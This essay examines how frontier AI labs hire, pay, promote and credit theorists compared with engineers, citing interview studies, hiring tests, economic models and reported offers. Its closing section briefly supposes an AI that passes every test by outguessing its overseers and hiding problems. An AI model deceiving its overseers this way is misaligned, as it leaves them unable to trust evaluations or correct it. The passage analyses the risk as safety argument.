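MATS repeated the exercise in the last quarter of 2025, with 23 interviews of hiring managers, research leads and funders. It again found a "strong preference for Iterators", although most of the technical organizations expected Connectors to gain value within two years. It also found that frontier labs separate safety research from the work of putting safety methods into products, which requires making a model safer without making it worse at things like coding or following instructions. Labs usually fill the product jobs from their own engineering staff, because the work takes years of experience with large software systems.

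The two studies agree, but they are not fully independent, because they come from the same organization and use the same categories. MATS also uses such findings to decide whom to train. In the first study, yams and colleagues promised anonymity and summarized the interviewees' consensus. In the second, one person conducted all the interviews, analyzed them and wrote the report, which MATS calls "a synthesis of interview impressions, not a quantitative study". Readers cannot tell how many interviewees worked at frontier labs or how many held a given opinion. The studies also do not cover the teams that train the models, where the preference for builders may be even stronger. The labs' own advertisements do support the main finding.

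### Résumés and coding tests

A recruiter is often the first person to read an application. In OpenAI's *Careers at The Frontier* (2025), Sarah Warkov, who recruits for the company's robotics group, said she reviewed more than 1,000 applicants a month. Ownership stood out to her, meaning that someone had built something from start to finish and could show the results. She valued published papers too, particularly from people who combined research with engineering. Warkov also searches for winners of Rubik's Cube competitions, so recruiters are evidently willing to use some rough signs of general ability.

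A skills test comes next. According to OpenAI's *Interview guide*, the format depends on the team and may be a coding session with an interviewer, a take-home project or a technical test. The guide gives no example of a test for theoretical work, though a team could presumably design one.

*Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, by Hume, is the most detailed public account of a lab's hiring test. Hume leads performance optimization at Anthropic and wrote a take-home test for engineers who make the company's models run faster. Candidates received a slow program for a simulated chip and had four hours, later two, to speed it up. More than 1,000 people have completed the test since early 2024, and dozens of them now work at Anthropic.

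Hume considers the test predictive. The candidate with by far the best score in the first batch soon found a way around a software bug that was blocking a launch. Several of the team's best engineers came directly from undergraduate study, and Anthropic might have rejected them for their thin résumés without the test. This is good evidence that the test finds capable engineers, but it doesn't show how the rejected candidates would have done. Hume has had to redesign the test because Claude kept catching up with the applicants. Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best human score within the two-hour limit, so the latest version uses unfamiliar puzzles that are less like the real job.

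Such a test would be much harder to write for theorists. A computer can measure in seconds whether a program runs faster, but most of yams and colleagues' interviewees recommended judging someone's reasoning about future AI systems through long conversations with several experts, usually spread over weeks. Only a few thought that scores on CodeSignal, a commercial programming test, would identify good conceptual thinkers as well.

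A coding test could screen out most of the best conceptual thinkers who apply to a lab, even if they tend to be good programmers. Suppose that 1,000 people apply and only the best 100 programmers pass the test. If coding skill and conceptual skill are uncorrelated, the 100 best conceptual thinkers pass at the same rate as everyone else, so about 10 of them get through. The two skills probably go together to some extent. If their correlation is 0.5 and both follow a bell curve, about 32 of the 100 thinkers pass, and the other 68 are rejected before they meet an interviewer who could judge their ideas.

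Thinkers in this example do as well on the test as other applicants if the two skills are uncorrelated, and better if they are correlated, so the test isn't biased against them. The lab loses most of them because it ranks people by one skill and keeps only the top tenth. If it rejected only the weaker half of the programmers, 50 of the 100 thinkers would pass with uncorrelated skills, and about 84 with a correlation of 0.5. The lab would then have 500 people to interview instead of 100.

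The numbers are invented, and no lab has published the real correlation among its applicants. The example also leaves out people who never apply. A theorist who reads that Anthropic conducts "all interviews in Python" for its alignment role may not apply.

### Interviews

At OpenAI, candidates who pass the skills test usually have four to six hours of final interviews with four to six people. OpenAI says the questions focus on the candidate's area of expertise, which should help a theorist who gets this far. But its interview guide describes a good answer only for engineers: a well-designed solution, high-quality code, the best possible speed and thorough tests.

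Senior candidates have to be builders as well. Red Avila, a recruiter who appeared with Warkov, said OpenAI had little room among its managers for royalty or "armchair philosophers", because its leaders are expected to write code and build prototypes themselves. Avila was praising hands-on leadership and may not have had theorists in mind. Avila also cited Lukasz Kaiser, who co-wrote the paper that introduced the transformer, as a model hire, and said recruiters care about what a candidate's ideas have done. By that standard, an idea can win someone a job once it has worked, which favors established researchers over newcomers with untested theories.

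Google DeepMind's safety team first screens candidates with a short interview that Farquhar and Shah designed so that practice would not help much. They do not use "leetcode", the short algorithm puzzles that programmers drill for job interviews. A small number of candidates then have about four longer interviews, and a few of them go on to meet particular teams. Candidates may use AI coding agents without limit in the engineering interviews, although Google DeepMind's general advice is not to use AI in live interviews unless an interviewer says otherwise. Farquhar and Shah expect that most candidates who refuse to use agents will fail. When an agent writes much of the code, the interview depends less on fluent programming and more on knowing what to build and noticing when the code is wrong.

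The safety team also asks applicants to explain in a paragraph why they want to join, and it looks for people who believe that AGI might come soon and could threaten humanity. An applicant's views on a theoretical question therefore affect the result, but the team is checking whether applicants share its broad outlook rather than how well they can develop or criticize an argument.

Some labs have tested theoretical skill more directly. In a 2022 discussion of openings on DeepMind's alignment teams, staff told applicants they might have to "derive some results in the interview itself". None of the current guides from the three labs mentions such an exercise, although interviewers may still use it.

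### Referrals and work trials

In the late 2025 interviews, MATS found that the strongest signal in safety hiring was having worked with the candidate, or hearing praise from a trusted colleague who had. Employers put this above credentials, interviews and even publications. Senior researchers are scarce and each can supervise only a few juniors, so an organization cannot take on someone who needs a lot of help. Google DeepMind likewise lets employees refer people they know, but only if they can vouch for the person's work.

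Labs' reliance on references helps a theorist who has spent a year arguing with a respected safety researcher, because that researcher can vouch for abilities a coding test doesn't measure. It hurts a mathematician whose references come from an ordinary university department, because employers discount academic praise. One employer told MATS that "every professor says their students are brilliant".

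Some of the organizations also wanted four-week work trials, to try out four or five times as many candidates. A good Iterator can finish several experiments in that time, but a Connector may have little to show because, according to yams and colleagues, Connectors need a long period of reading and debate before they produce anything important. Other employers told MATS that even three-month fellowships were often too short to tell independent researchers from those who do well only under close supervision. Longer trials would be fairer to theorists but would take more of senior researchers' time.

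### Should theorists have to code?

The labs' best argument for testing everyone's coding is that a theorist who cannot program cannot test their own ideas. Someone else has to build the experiment, and the people who could do it already have a backlog. Bugs in training code are also easy to miss, so if the experiment fails, a theorist who cannot read the code will not know whether the theory or the program was wrong. A theorist who can code can also discard weak ideas early, which would answer the complaint about "idea guys".

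Yet a lab could divide the work between theorists and engineers. Anthropic compares AI research with physics, where theorists and experimenters have had separate careers for about a century and nobody expects a theorist to build a particle detector. The comparison is imperfect, because physicists have precise theories that experimenters can use to decide what to look for, and deep learning researchers have few. But a company with thousands of employees could still pair a theorist with an engineer if it thought the ideas were worth the engineer's time.

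Programming is also of limited use for arguments about systems that can outwit their overseers. An experiment may check one step, such as whether a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, but the rest depends on careful reasoning. The labs' published descriptions of their interviews contain little about how they would judge such reasoning.

The need to test ideas therefore justifies a minimum level of coding skill, but it gives little reason to prefer the best programmer among those who reach it. Google DeepMind's safety team seems close to this position, since it wants researchers who are fairly skilled engineers and lets them use coding agents. Anthropic and OpenAI ask for more coding skill in their alignment job advertisements. The people they hire will spend most of their time building and running experiments, which is a fair reason to test coding for those jobs but does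 not explain why the labs advertise so few jobs in which theory is the main work.

A lab would have trouble finding out whether its hiring strikes the right balance between engineering and theory. It notices when a new employee cannot cope with the codebase, but it rarely learns what a rejected theorist went on to discover, and even more rarely what that person might have discovered at the lab.

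## Pay, promotion, computing power and credit

A lab can reward its staff with money, promotion, computing power and credit for finished models. Reporters have covered the largest pay packages closely, and several labs publish lists of the people who worked on their models, but outsiders know little about how managers judge researchers. Economists have a general explanation of why employers reward work they can measure and what happens to work they can't measure.

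### The multitask model

Holmstrom and Milgrom used schoolteachers to illustrate the problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). Supporters of paying teachers according to their students' test scores expected teachers to work harder. Critics replied that teachers would drill the basic skills being tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. Both sides could be right, because a bonus affects how people divide their time as well as how hard they work.

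In the simplest version of the model, an employee spends m hours on a task the employer can measure and u hours on one it cannot. The employer observes x = m + ε, where ε is random error. It pays a wage of αx + β, where β is a fixed salary and α is the bonus for each unit of measured work. The burden of the work on the employee, C(m + u), depends only on total hours. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy working up to a point, so someone on a fixed salary still does some work and is willing to divide it as the employer asks.

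For example, suppose a researcher is happiest working 40 hours a week, and working T hours instead causes discomfort worth (T − 40)² dollars. On a fixed salary, the researcher works 40 hours and has no reason to object if the manager asks for 25 hours on making training faster and 15 on analyzing how the model might fail. Suppose the lab then adds a bonus of $10 for each hour's worth of measured progress on speed. Moving an hour from analysis to speed earns the researcher $10 and adds no discomfort, so all 15 hours move. The researcher also works longer, until the discomfort of one more hour, 2(T − 40), reaches $10 at 45 hours. The lab gains 20 hours of work on speed and loses all 15 hours of analysis.

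Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that if a job is worthless unless the employee also does a task that isn't measured, the best bonus is zero, even for an employee who doesn't mind an uncertain income. They used this result to explain why homeowners rarely pay builders extra for finishing on time. The bonus would make the builder hurry, and the homeowner would have trouble checking the details.

The result is less extreme when the unmeasured task is useful but not essential, and when the two tasks do not compete hour for hour. For an employee who doesn't mind risk, the best bonus is then

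α = B(m) − d × B(u),

where B(m) is the value to the employer of one more hour of measured work, B(u) is the value of one more hour of unmeasured work, and d is how many unmeasured hours each extra measured hour displaces. If the two values are $300 and $400 and each extra hour on speed displaces half an hour of analysis, the best bonus is $100. If it displaces a whole hour, the formula gives minus $100, and the lab should pay no bonus for speed at all.

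Measured work can also help unmeasured work, in which case d is negative and the best bonus rises. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, believes something like this. In Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, he said that researchers cannot understand the systems side of their work unless they write the code, and credited much of Alec Radford's success to looking closely at data he had collected with his own programs. If McGrew is right, a lab that rewards its theorists for building things may get better theories.

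Holmstrom and Milgrom also proposed putting the tasks that are easy to measure into one job and the rest into another. The employer can then offer a strong bonus in the measured job without drawing anyone away from the unmeasured work. Frontier labs have mostly done the opposite, giving engineers and researchers a single title and expecting everyone to do some engineering and some research. This has the advantages McGrew describes, but it is also where rewarding measured results can do the most harm to analysis.

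The model does not predict that engineers will earn more than theorists. The lab can set the fixed salary β as high as it likes, so a theorist on a flat salary could out-earn an engineer with a large bonus. The model also treats the employer as the only source of rewards. Even if a lab pays everyone a flat salary, rivals can still make offers to people whose results they have heard about, and colleagues can still admire those people.

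### A saving and a failure that never happens

Chip utilization is the share of a chip's maximum speed that a training run uses. If an engineer raises it from 40 to 44 percent on a run that would have cost $500 million, the run needs only 40/44, or about 91 percent, of the chip time. That saves about $45 million if cost is proportional to time. The change shows up on a monitoring screen within hours, and the engineer can cite the saving at the next performance review.

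Suppose also that an analyst finds a flaw in the plan for releasing the model, and fixing it cuts the chance of a $10 billion failure from 2 percent to 1 percent. The fix is worth 1 percent of $10 billion, or $100 million, which is more than twice the engineer's saving. But of 100 labs in the same position, 98 would have avoided the failure without the fix. In one, the fix prevents the failure, but people there can't know that it did. In the last, the failure happens despite the fix, and the analyst appears to have done a bad job.

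Counting failures after release would not settle the matter either. To tell a 1 percent failure rate from a 2 percent one by the usual statistical standards, a lab would have to release roughly 2,300 models with the fix and another 2,300 without it.

Managers can reasonably discount the analyst's $100 million figure, because it depends on two estimated probabilities and no one can check a claim to have made a disaster less likely. If they see only a 40 percent chance that the flaw was real, the fix is worth $40 million to them, slightly less than the engineer's saving. But managers who give the analyst no credit because nothing went wrong are valuing the fix at zero.

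Factories have a similar problem with maintenance. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) draws on more than a dozen case studies in industries including cars, semiconductors and chemicals. A manager whose factory is behind schedule can make people work harder or give them time to improve the process. Overtime raises output at once. Finding the cause of a defect can raise output permanently, but takes months for simple processes and sometimes years for product development. Staff under pressure therefore skip maintenance, and output rises for a while because machines do not wear out immediately. When the machines start to fail, the pressure grows and staff have even less time for maintenance.

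Attention from senior people can make this worse. At one company, senior vice-presidents reviewed the performance of individual machines, and staff concluded that they had to keep the machines running no matter what. *Superstitious Learning*, an article in The Systems Thinker, argues that companies reward "the heroes who put out the fires" instead of people who prevent them. It quotes the interviewee whose remark became the title of Repenning and Sterman's article.

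None of these companies was an AI lab, and the neglected work was maintenance, which is a kind of engineering. A research engineer who fixes a crashed training run probably earns more thanks than one whose design would have prevented the crash, so engineers can lose credit for prevention too. But they can at least compare the number of crashes before and after a redesign, while a theorist who warns about a system that no one has built has no failures to count.

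### The largest offers of 2025

In the summer of 2025, Meta tried to hire leading people from its rivals for a new superintelligence lab. Axios' *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg* (2025) collects the reported offers, and The Japan Times and *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* give more detail on some of them.

| Person | Background | Reported offer | Response or outcome |
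|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Tulloch | Researcher and co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab | Up to $1.5 billion over at least six years | Meta called the report "inaccurate and ridiculous"; Tulloch refused, but joined a few months later |
| Matt Deitke | Researcher who started the Molmo chatbot at the Allen Institute for AI | $250 million over four years | Joined Meta |
| Ruoming Pang | Engineer and manager who ran Apple's AI models team | More than $200 million over several years | Joined Meta; Apple did not try to match the offer |
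| Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai | Researchers who helped start OpenAI's Zurich office | $100 million signing bonus | Joined Meta; Beyer called the figure "fake news" |

The amounts are uncertain because most were reported by unnamed people and much of the pay was in shares. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* quotes a Meta spokesperson as saying that others had "misrepresented" its offers "all over the place". It also reports that Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told employees that only a few leadership roles commanded a premium.

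Most of the people in the table are researchers, which counts against the idea that labs value infrastructure engineers above everyone else. Pang is the closest to an exception. The Japan Times calls Pang a former "distinguished engineer", a senior technical grade at Apple, but Fortune (2025) describes the job as head of foundation models. Meta was paying for someone who had led the development of models, and it is hard to say how much of that work is engineering. The new lab's scientific leader, Shengjia Zhao, was also a researcher and had helped create ChatGPT and GPT-4.

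However, the offers are not evidence that theorists are paid well. Everyone in the table was known for building models or for leading people who did. Meta also hired Trapit Bansal, Jason Wei and Hyung Won Chung from OpenAI, all of whom had worked on reasoning models, which Meta lacked. Reporters are more likely to hear about an offer to a famous researcher than one to an engineer little known outside the lab, so the table may understate what the best engineers earned.

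Well-known scientists continued to change jobs in 2026. Fortune's Jeremy Kahn covered the departures of star researchers from Google DeepMind in *As top talent leaves Google DeepMind, some question if the lab can* (2026). One of them, John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, went to Anthropic. According to 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026), a Chinese article about the company's recruiting, Anthropic also hired Jelani Nelson, a theoretical computer scientist who headed the computer science division at Berkeley. Nelson's move shows that a frontier lab will recruit a leading theorist, but the article does not give his salary or describe his job. It also reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned staff that more people were joining for the money and not for the mission.

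### Pay for everyone else

The best figures on what a frontier lab spends on its staff come from Anthropic's preparations to go public. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, put the cost at about $107,000 per employee per month. According to IT之家's *人均月烧10万美元，Anthropic员工成本曝光* (2026), this was in the third quarter of 2026, when Anthropic had about 5,300 employees, and $1.1 billion of the $1.7 billion was in shares. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) gives personnel costs of $3.152 billion for the first half of the year.

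These totals include payroll taxes and cover salespeople and lawyers as well as technical staff, so they don't show whether engineers earn more than theorists. Shares make up nearly two thirds of the cost. The value of an employee's shares depends mainly on how the whole company does and when the employee received them, so an engineer and a theorist who got equal grants on the same day would gain equally if the price rose. Paying in shares therefore weakens the link between an individual's measured results and their pay, as Holmstrom and Milgrom would recommend, although the company still decides the size of each grant.

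Reports from other countries don't separate theorists from other staff either. *AI researchers command lavish salaries* (Globes, 2026) gives a single pay range for researchers and engineers in demand in Israel, 50,000 to 90,000 shekels a month before stock options, because their roles sometimes overlap. It also reports that Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI, included academics and mathematicians among its first recruits in Israel, one of them a three-time winner of an international mathematics competition for students.

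智能涌现's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂* reports that ordinary AI researchers at large Chinese companies earn two to three million yuan a year. It says 10 to 20 people at each company earn more than ten million, and a few earn more than 100 million (roughly $14 million). ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) puts the top packages much lower, at 20 million yuan.

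According to 智能涌现, Chinese employers set an ordinary researcher's pay by their best-known papers and their experience on core projects. A theorist might have well-known papers but would have trouble showing experience on core projects. ChinaTechNews reports that Tencent hired about 30 engineers from ByteDance's model team over the past year to strengthen AI infrastructure, data engineering and visual computing. They included both an infrastructure specialist and the head of basic research on vision.

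### Why rivals bid for training experience

The commentator 宁明亮Seerning reports in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (2026) that recruiters justify high pay with arithmetic much like the utilization example. They point out that training a leading model often costs more than $100 million, and that one excellent person can save tens of millions in computing costs by improving the training strategy. Seerning thinks employers are buying insurance, since they ask how much they would lose if a rival got the person. They pay the most for people who can remove whatever is currently holding the company back, so different people become valuable when that obstacle changes.

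If Seerning is right, labs do pay to avoid losses that have not happened yet. Everyone in the business has seen training runs fail, so an employer can easily imagine what it would lose if the person who keeps them going left. An analyst who halved the chance of a disaster lacks that advantage, because rival labs cannot see a failure that never happened and so have no reason to make an offer.

Experimenters also have knowledge that is hard to get without hiring them. 智能涌现 compares it to a recipe that includes the size of the model, the mixture of data and many small tricks learned through failed runs. But once a theorist publishes a proof, any lab can use the theorem for free, so the theorist gains bargaining power only if employers expect more good theorems from the same person. This happened with Greg Yang, who helped work out at Microsoft how to carry a learning rate over from narrow networks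 to wide ones, and then became a co-founder of xAI.

High turnover makes slow work harder to reward. Seerning cites figures from People in AI, which tracks the industry's workforce, showing that Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785. The median researcher at Anthropic had been there for 0.8 years, partly because the company had grown so fast. A theorist whose prediction takes three years to come true may have a new manager or employer by then.

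### Performance reviews and promotion

No frontier lab appears to publish the criteria it uses to promote researchers. Anthropic's job advertisements mention internal performance ladders but not what people have to do to climb them. Mark Chen has said that OpenAI's research managers are often the people who previously did the best research. This suggests that results count heavily there, although "best" could include a theoretical idea that turned out to work.

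DeepSeek, the Chinese lab, is an exception because it reportedly sets no performance targets. According to 财经故事荟's *年薪千万不如估值百亿* (2026), an employee's assigned work takes about half the day, and the rest is free for exploration. This is close to the fixed-salary contract in the multitask model, and it should make people more willing to spend time on ideas with no early results. The arrangement depends on the founder, Liang Wenfeng, who says that keeping the team together is the company's greatest challenge. Rivals have still hired several of its main researchers. One of them, a lead author of the paper on DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, reportedly joined ByteDance for a package of nearly 100 million yuan. So even if DeepSeek doesn't measure its researchers' performance, rivals can still reward them for publicly visible results.

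Google provides a rare example of how high an engineer can rise. Jeff Dean and Sanjay Ghemawat were the only two people at level 11, the grade of Senior Google Fellow, until Dean left in August 2026 to start a company. They made their names by building the software that let Google spread enormous computations over thousands of ordinary machines. Dean was also Google's chief scientist, so the company evidently did not make him choose between engineering and science. But most of the work that earned these promotions predates large language models, so the example is weak evidence of how Google DeepMind promotes people today.

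Conceptual work can also bring recognition when it affects the product. McGrew said that designing a model's personality takes a great deal of human thought, and named Joanne Jang at OpenAI and Amanda Askell at Anthropic as people who do it well. McGrew said they were not "research practitioners". Askell is a philosopher by training, and millions of people encounter this work when they use Claude.

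### Computing power as a reward and a cause of success

Many researchers want chips more than they want a large team. Mark Zuckerberg told The Information in July 2025 that people joining Meta's new lab asked for the most chips and the fewest people reporting to them. Colleagues see a large allocation as a sign that leadership believes in someone's work, which is one reason OpenAI's promise of computing power to its Superalignment team drew so much attention.

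Chips also help people produce the results that earn them more chips. Suppose two researchers have equally good ideas, and each experiment has a 10 percent chance of producing an important improvement. One has enough computing power for 20 experiments and the other for five. The first has an 88 percent chance of at least one success, compared with 41 percent for the second. If the lab then gives more chips to whoever succeeded, it will usually favor the person who had more to begin with. The sociologist Robert Merton called this kind of cumulative advantage in science the Matthew effect.

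People can keep this advantage when they change jobs. 智能涌现 reports that only a few Chinese companies have enough chips for anyone to learn how to train a model on 10,000 of them, and one recruiter estimated that just 200 people in the country could lead a large pre-training project. Liu Yu, a former research director at the AI company SenseTime, had run training on more than 4,000 chips in 2024, when few people had experience with even 1,000. When Liu left to start a company, so many investors approached that Liu turned most of them away.

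It is hard to say how much of this is unfair. A lab with limited chips should give more of them to people who use them well, and past success is some evidence of that. When Chen and Jakub Pachocki ranked OpenAI's projects, they could also have moved chips to a promising idea with no results yet. The lab makes a mistake if it compares people's results without considering how many chips each person had. In the example, the researcher with five experiments could be as good as the other, and a single success would be more impressive coming from that researcher.

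Many theorists need few chips. A small allocation does not directly hurt a mathematician who writes proofs, but it may make them look unimportant to colleagues who treat chips as a sign of rank. A theorist who wants to test a prediction about large models does need chips, and has to compete for them with people whose last experiment worked.

### Who gets named in model reports

Academic scientists use the order of authors on a paper to show who deserves the most credit. McGrew found this habit troublesome at OpenAI. Engineers tended to assume they were all building one product, but researchers from universities worried about who would be first and last author. McGrew sometimes had to ask people to share credit for a breakthrough they could have reached alone, because two or three of them would get there faster together. For a while, OpenAI listed itself as the first author on some papers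 so that nobody could fight over the position.

The GPT-4 Technical Report (2023) asks readers to cite OpenAI as its author. At the end, it groups staff by the work they did and lists their names alphabetically. The pre-training section names leads for throughput, for uptime and stability, and for hardware correctness, and credits a group of people with "training run babysitting". Few academic papers would give such work its own heading. At least a few people at OpenAI therefore got credit for work that prevents problems. The list has no heading for theory, though a theorist could appear under optimization and architecture. It credits four people with "acceleration forecasting", which looked at whether releasing GPT-4 would speed up competition among AI developers.

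Meta ranked contributors to Llama 3 by how long they worked on it. Its 2024 report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, defines core contributors as people who worked on the project for at least two thirds of its duration, and contributors as those who worked on it for at least a fifth. Each group is listed alphabetically. This method avoids arguments about whose work mattered most. But it excludes someone who spent two weeks on a calculation that changed the whole design, and counts someone who did routine work throughout as a core contributor.

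Google's first Gemini report (2023) groups names by responsibility and impact instead, in random order within each group. Leads were in charge of part of the project, core contributors had a significant impact throughout, and contributors were partly involved. As the teams grew, being listed came to mean less. The report on Gemini 2.5 (2025) has more than 3,000 authors, and the initials of the first 43 spell out a joke about the model's speed. Readers can't tell from such a list who had the important ideas.

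DeepSeek's report on its V3 model (2024) lists researchers and engineers together under "Research & Engineering", with separate headings for data annotation and for business and compliance. The report on V4 has nearly 300 authors and marks ten core researchers as having left, according to 财经故事荟. Anthropic's model card for Claude 3 (2024), by contrast, credits only the company.

The more informative lists also help recruiters. OpenAI's credits for o1, its first reasoning model, name a group of "foundational contributors" to the reasoning research. The group includes Bansal, Wei, Chung, Zhao and another researcher, Hongyu Ren, all of whom Meta hired in 2025. Meta surely knew about them already, because researchers at different labs know one another. But a public list gives people proof of what they did, and rivals a reason to rank them above colleagues listed further down. A lab that names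 its people prominently may have to pay more to keep them.

### What secrecy does to people who need to publish

The frontier labs now publish much less about how they train their models. The GPT-4 report gives no details of the model's size, architecture, hardware or training data, citing competition and safety. McGrew said that OpenAI staff would sometimes read an academic paper and recognize something the company had discovered long before. The academics got the public credit, and OpenAI's staff could not say they had been first.

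Google DeepMind, which had been more open, also tightened its rules. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the lab was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and that researchers had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. One former researcher told the newspaper that being unable to publish was a "career killer". Google DeepMind replied that its policies still allowed teams to publish and contribute to the wider field.

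Secrecy affects engineers less than theorists because engineers can point to a product. An engineer who led the networking for GPT-4 can say so, and an employer who has used GPT-4 knows it worked, even without knowing how. If a theorist explains why a training method fails at large scale but the company keeps the explanation secret, an employer has nothing to read or try. Dario Amodei's early document on scaling was never published either, but he went on to show the value of its argument publicly by leading the training of GPT-3, a larger project than most theorists get to direct.

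The effect is probably smaller in safety research, where Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind still publish a good deal, partly because they want other labs to adopt the same precautions. It is likely to be worst for theorists who study why models learn and how to train them better, since a rival could use their results immediately. Some of what the labs hide gets out through job interviews. 智能涌现 reports that Chinese researchers often reveal their team's methods to a competitor during an interview, long before they change jobs. A theorist could do the same, but a competitor that has heard the complete explanation has less reason to make an offer.

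## Whether theory has earned its lower standing

Labs advertise few jobs for theorists and find their work hard to reward, but theorists may have less standing simply because the field has learned more from experiments. Even if theory deserves its low standing as a guide to training models, theorists' warnings about danger from systems that nobody can test yet could still deserve attention.

### How experiments correct mistakes

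In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes and found that the loss fell along smooth curves as they added parameters, data or computation. From these curves, they recommended that a lab with ten times the computation train a model about 5.5 times larger on about 1.8 times as much text.

Two years later a DeepMind team repeated the exercise and concluded that size and text should both grow about 3.2 times. The OpenAI team had shrunk the learning rate on the same schedule in every run, which made short runs look worse than they should have. To test the new rule, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. It used about as much computation as the older, 280-billion-parameter Gopher but learned from more than four times as much text. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

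The mistake was expensive because labs had spent two years training models that were too large for their data. But the DeepMind team found and fixed it by training more models, without first explaining why loss falls along a curve.

Much of what labs do also works without a proof. Adam, a popular method for adjusting a model's parameters, came with a proof in 2014 that it would settle on good answers to a simple class of problems. In 2018 other researchers found an error in the proof and a simple problem on which Adam fails. Engineers mostly kept using Adam because it trained their networks well. Theory still gave them useful methods, even for problems it didn't cover. For example, momentum, which carries part of each adjustment over into the next, comes from the study of smooth, bowl-shaped problems with a single lowest point. It also helps train neural networks, even though training them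 is not a problem of that kind.

Some safety researchers regard most theory of machine learning as doomed and expect theory about alignment to do even worse. People can at least test a theory of learning on a real network. Singular learning theory (SLT), for example, uses a number, λ, to measure how complex a trained model is. If many settings of the parameters work about equally well, λ is small, and a network with millions of parameters can behave like a much simpler one. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* argues that the theory fails "to first order" on a network that learns clock arithmetic, because it gets the growth of λ wrong by more than a constant factor. The theory's supporters can dispute this by measuring λ themselves.

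A theorist who studies how a superintelligent system would behave has no such system to measure. *leogao's Shortform* makes the related point that progress in AI's abilities is easier to verify than progress in its alignment. An AI that makes a trillion dollars is clearly capable, but nobody knows of an equally simple result that would prove an AI is aligned. leogao thinks such a result may exist and wants researchers to look for one. The same reasoning has made leogao less dismissive of work on aligning current models, at least if the first AGI turns out to resemble them.

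Experiments can also reduce the influence of prestige. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* complains that AI researchers used to seek a working theory of thought and now mostly train huge networks on huge amounts of data. A reader commented that before there were working systems to study, people judged whether a theory was right mostly by "the status of whoever advanced it". If so, labs that favor experiments have replaced one kind of deference with a test that a junior employee can pass. This may be the best reason for the labs' preference, though it only applies to questions that an experiment can answer.

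Others argue that there is too little time for theory. If making AI safe takes decades of conceptual work, the field will probably not finish before dangerous systems exist, so a researcher who wants to make a difference should bet that experiments on present methods will be enough. This is a sensible way for one person to choose a project, but it gives no reason to think the theorists are wrong. A lab's leaders, unlike a single researcher, can also gain time by building the systems more slowly.

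### What researchers remember about failed arguments

People inside labs also distrust theory because they remember critics who were wrong. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) quotes a former frontier lab researcher who said that people at the labs remember what AI was like two and four years earlier, along with "all the arguments people brought up at that time", which "just turned out to be false".

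Those arguments were doubts about how fast AI would improve, not warnings about safety. Their failure counts against theorists who predicted that progress would stall. But some people who expected rapid progress were also reasoning ahead of the results, as Dario Amodei did in his early document on the "big blob of compute". The researcher's memory is therefore partly evidence that one theory predicted progress better than another.

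The interviewees also worried about dangers that no one had yet demonstrated. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, though no AI system had yet improved itself repeatedly. They could see AI getting better at programming, but their concern depended on an argument about what would follow.

In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 of the 182 people they had invited: seven current and four former frontier lab researchers, nine academics, three people from other companies and two from nonprofits. They found ten of the 25 through recommendations or professional contacts. One author devised the categories for sorting the answers, and no second person checked them. All 11 current and former lab participants were research scientists, so the study cannot show whether engineers trust theory less than scientists do.

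People at the labs may also remember failed critics selectively. Some participants said that firm believers in AI tend to leave universities for the labs, and more skeptical participants said that labs have reason to exaggerate progress because they depend on investors. Academics have their own bias toward criticism. A professor told Field and colleagues that skepticism is part of academic culture, where "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough".

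### Dangers that present models cannot show

The main argument against discounting theory is that some dangers may appear only in systems that do not exist yet. Suppose a lab will have a dangerous system in three years, and protecting against it takes two years of work. If the lab starts now, it finishes a year early. If it waits until the danger appears in that system, it spends two years unprotected. If the same problem appears in a weaker model a year earlier and the lab starts then, it is still unprotected for a year.

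Experimenters can reply that weaker models usually show problems early, and that a lab can train a flawed model on purpose to study the flaw. This helps with many dangers, but less with an AI that passes every test by outguessing its overseers. A weaker model that tried this would get caught, and its overseers might conclude that their tests work. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that keeping control of a model depends partly on developers holding it back, by choice or under an obligation, "when something looks wrong", but an AI of this kind might show no sign of a problem.

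A former lab researcher whom Field and colleagues interviewed described the same difficulty with red lines, limits that should trigger a strong response from a company or government. A limit set too early could block useful work, and one set too late would be "useless when you actually need them". A forecasting researcher added that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the danger people worry about. A lab that insists on a measured result faces this problem too, because it may measure something much narrower than the original concern. A current lab researcher also warned that any fixed threshold people choose now might look "pretty silly" later.

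Testing also tends to miss rare failures. If a model fails on one input in a million, 10,000 random tests have a 99 percent chance of finding no failures. Some theorists therefore want proofs, which can cover every input. But a proof rules out only the failures its author has defined. Nobody has a precise definition of acting in people's interests, so a model could satisfy the theorem and still do harm that the definition omits.

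Physicists have had to rely on theory when an experiment was too dangerous. In 1942 Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb would set off a runaway reaction in the air. Hans Bethe and others calculated that it would not, and the project went ahead. But theorists were badly wrong about Castle Bravo, a 1954 American hydrogen bomb test. The designers expected about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the explosion. Bethe had well-tested physics to work with, but people who reason about superintelligence have much less to go on. Their arguments therefore need careful checking, though any mistakes could understate the danger as well as overstate it.

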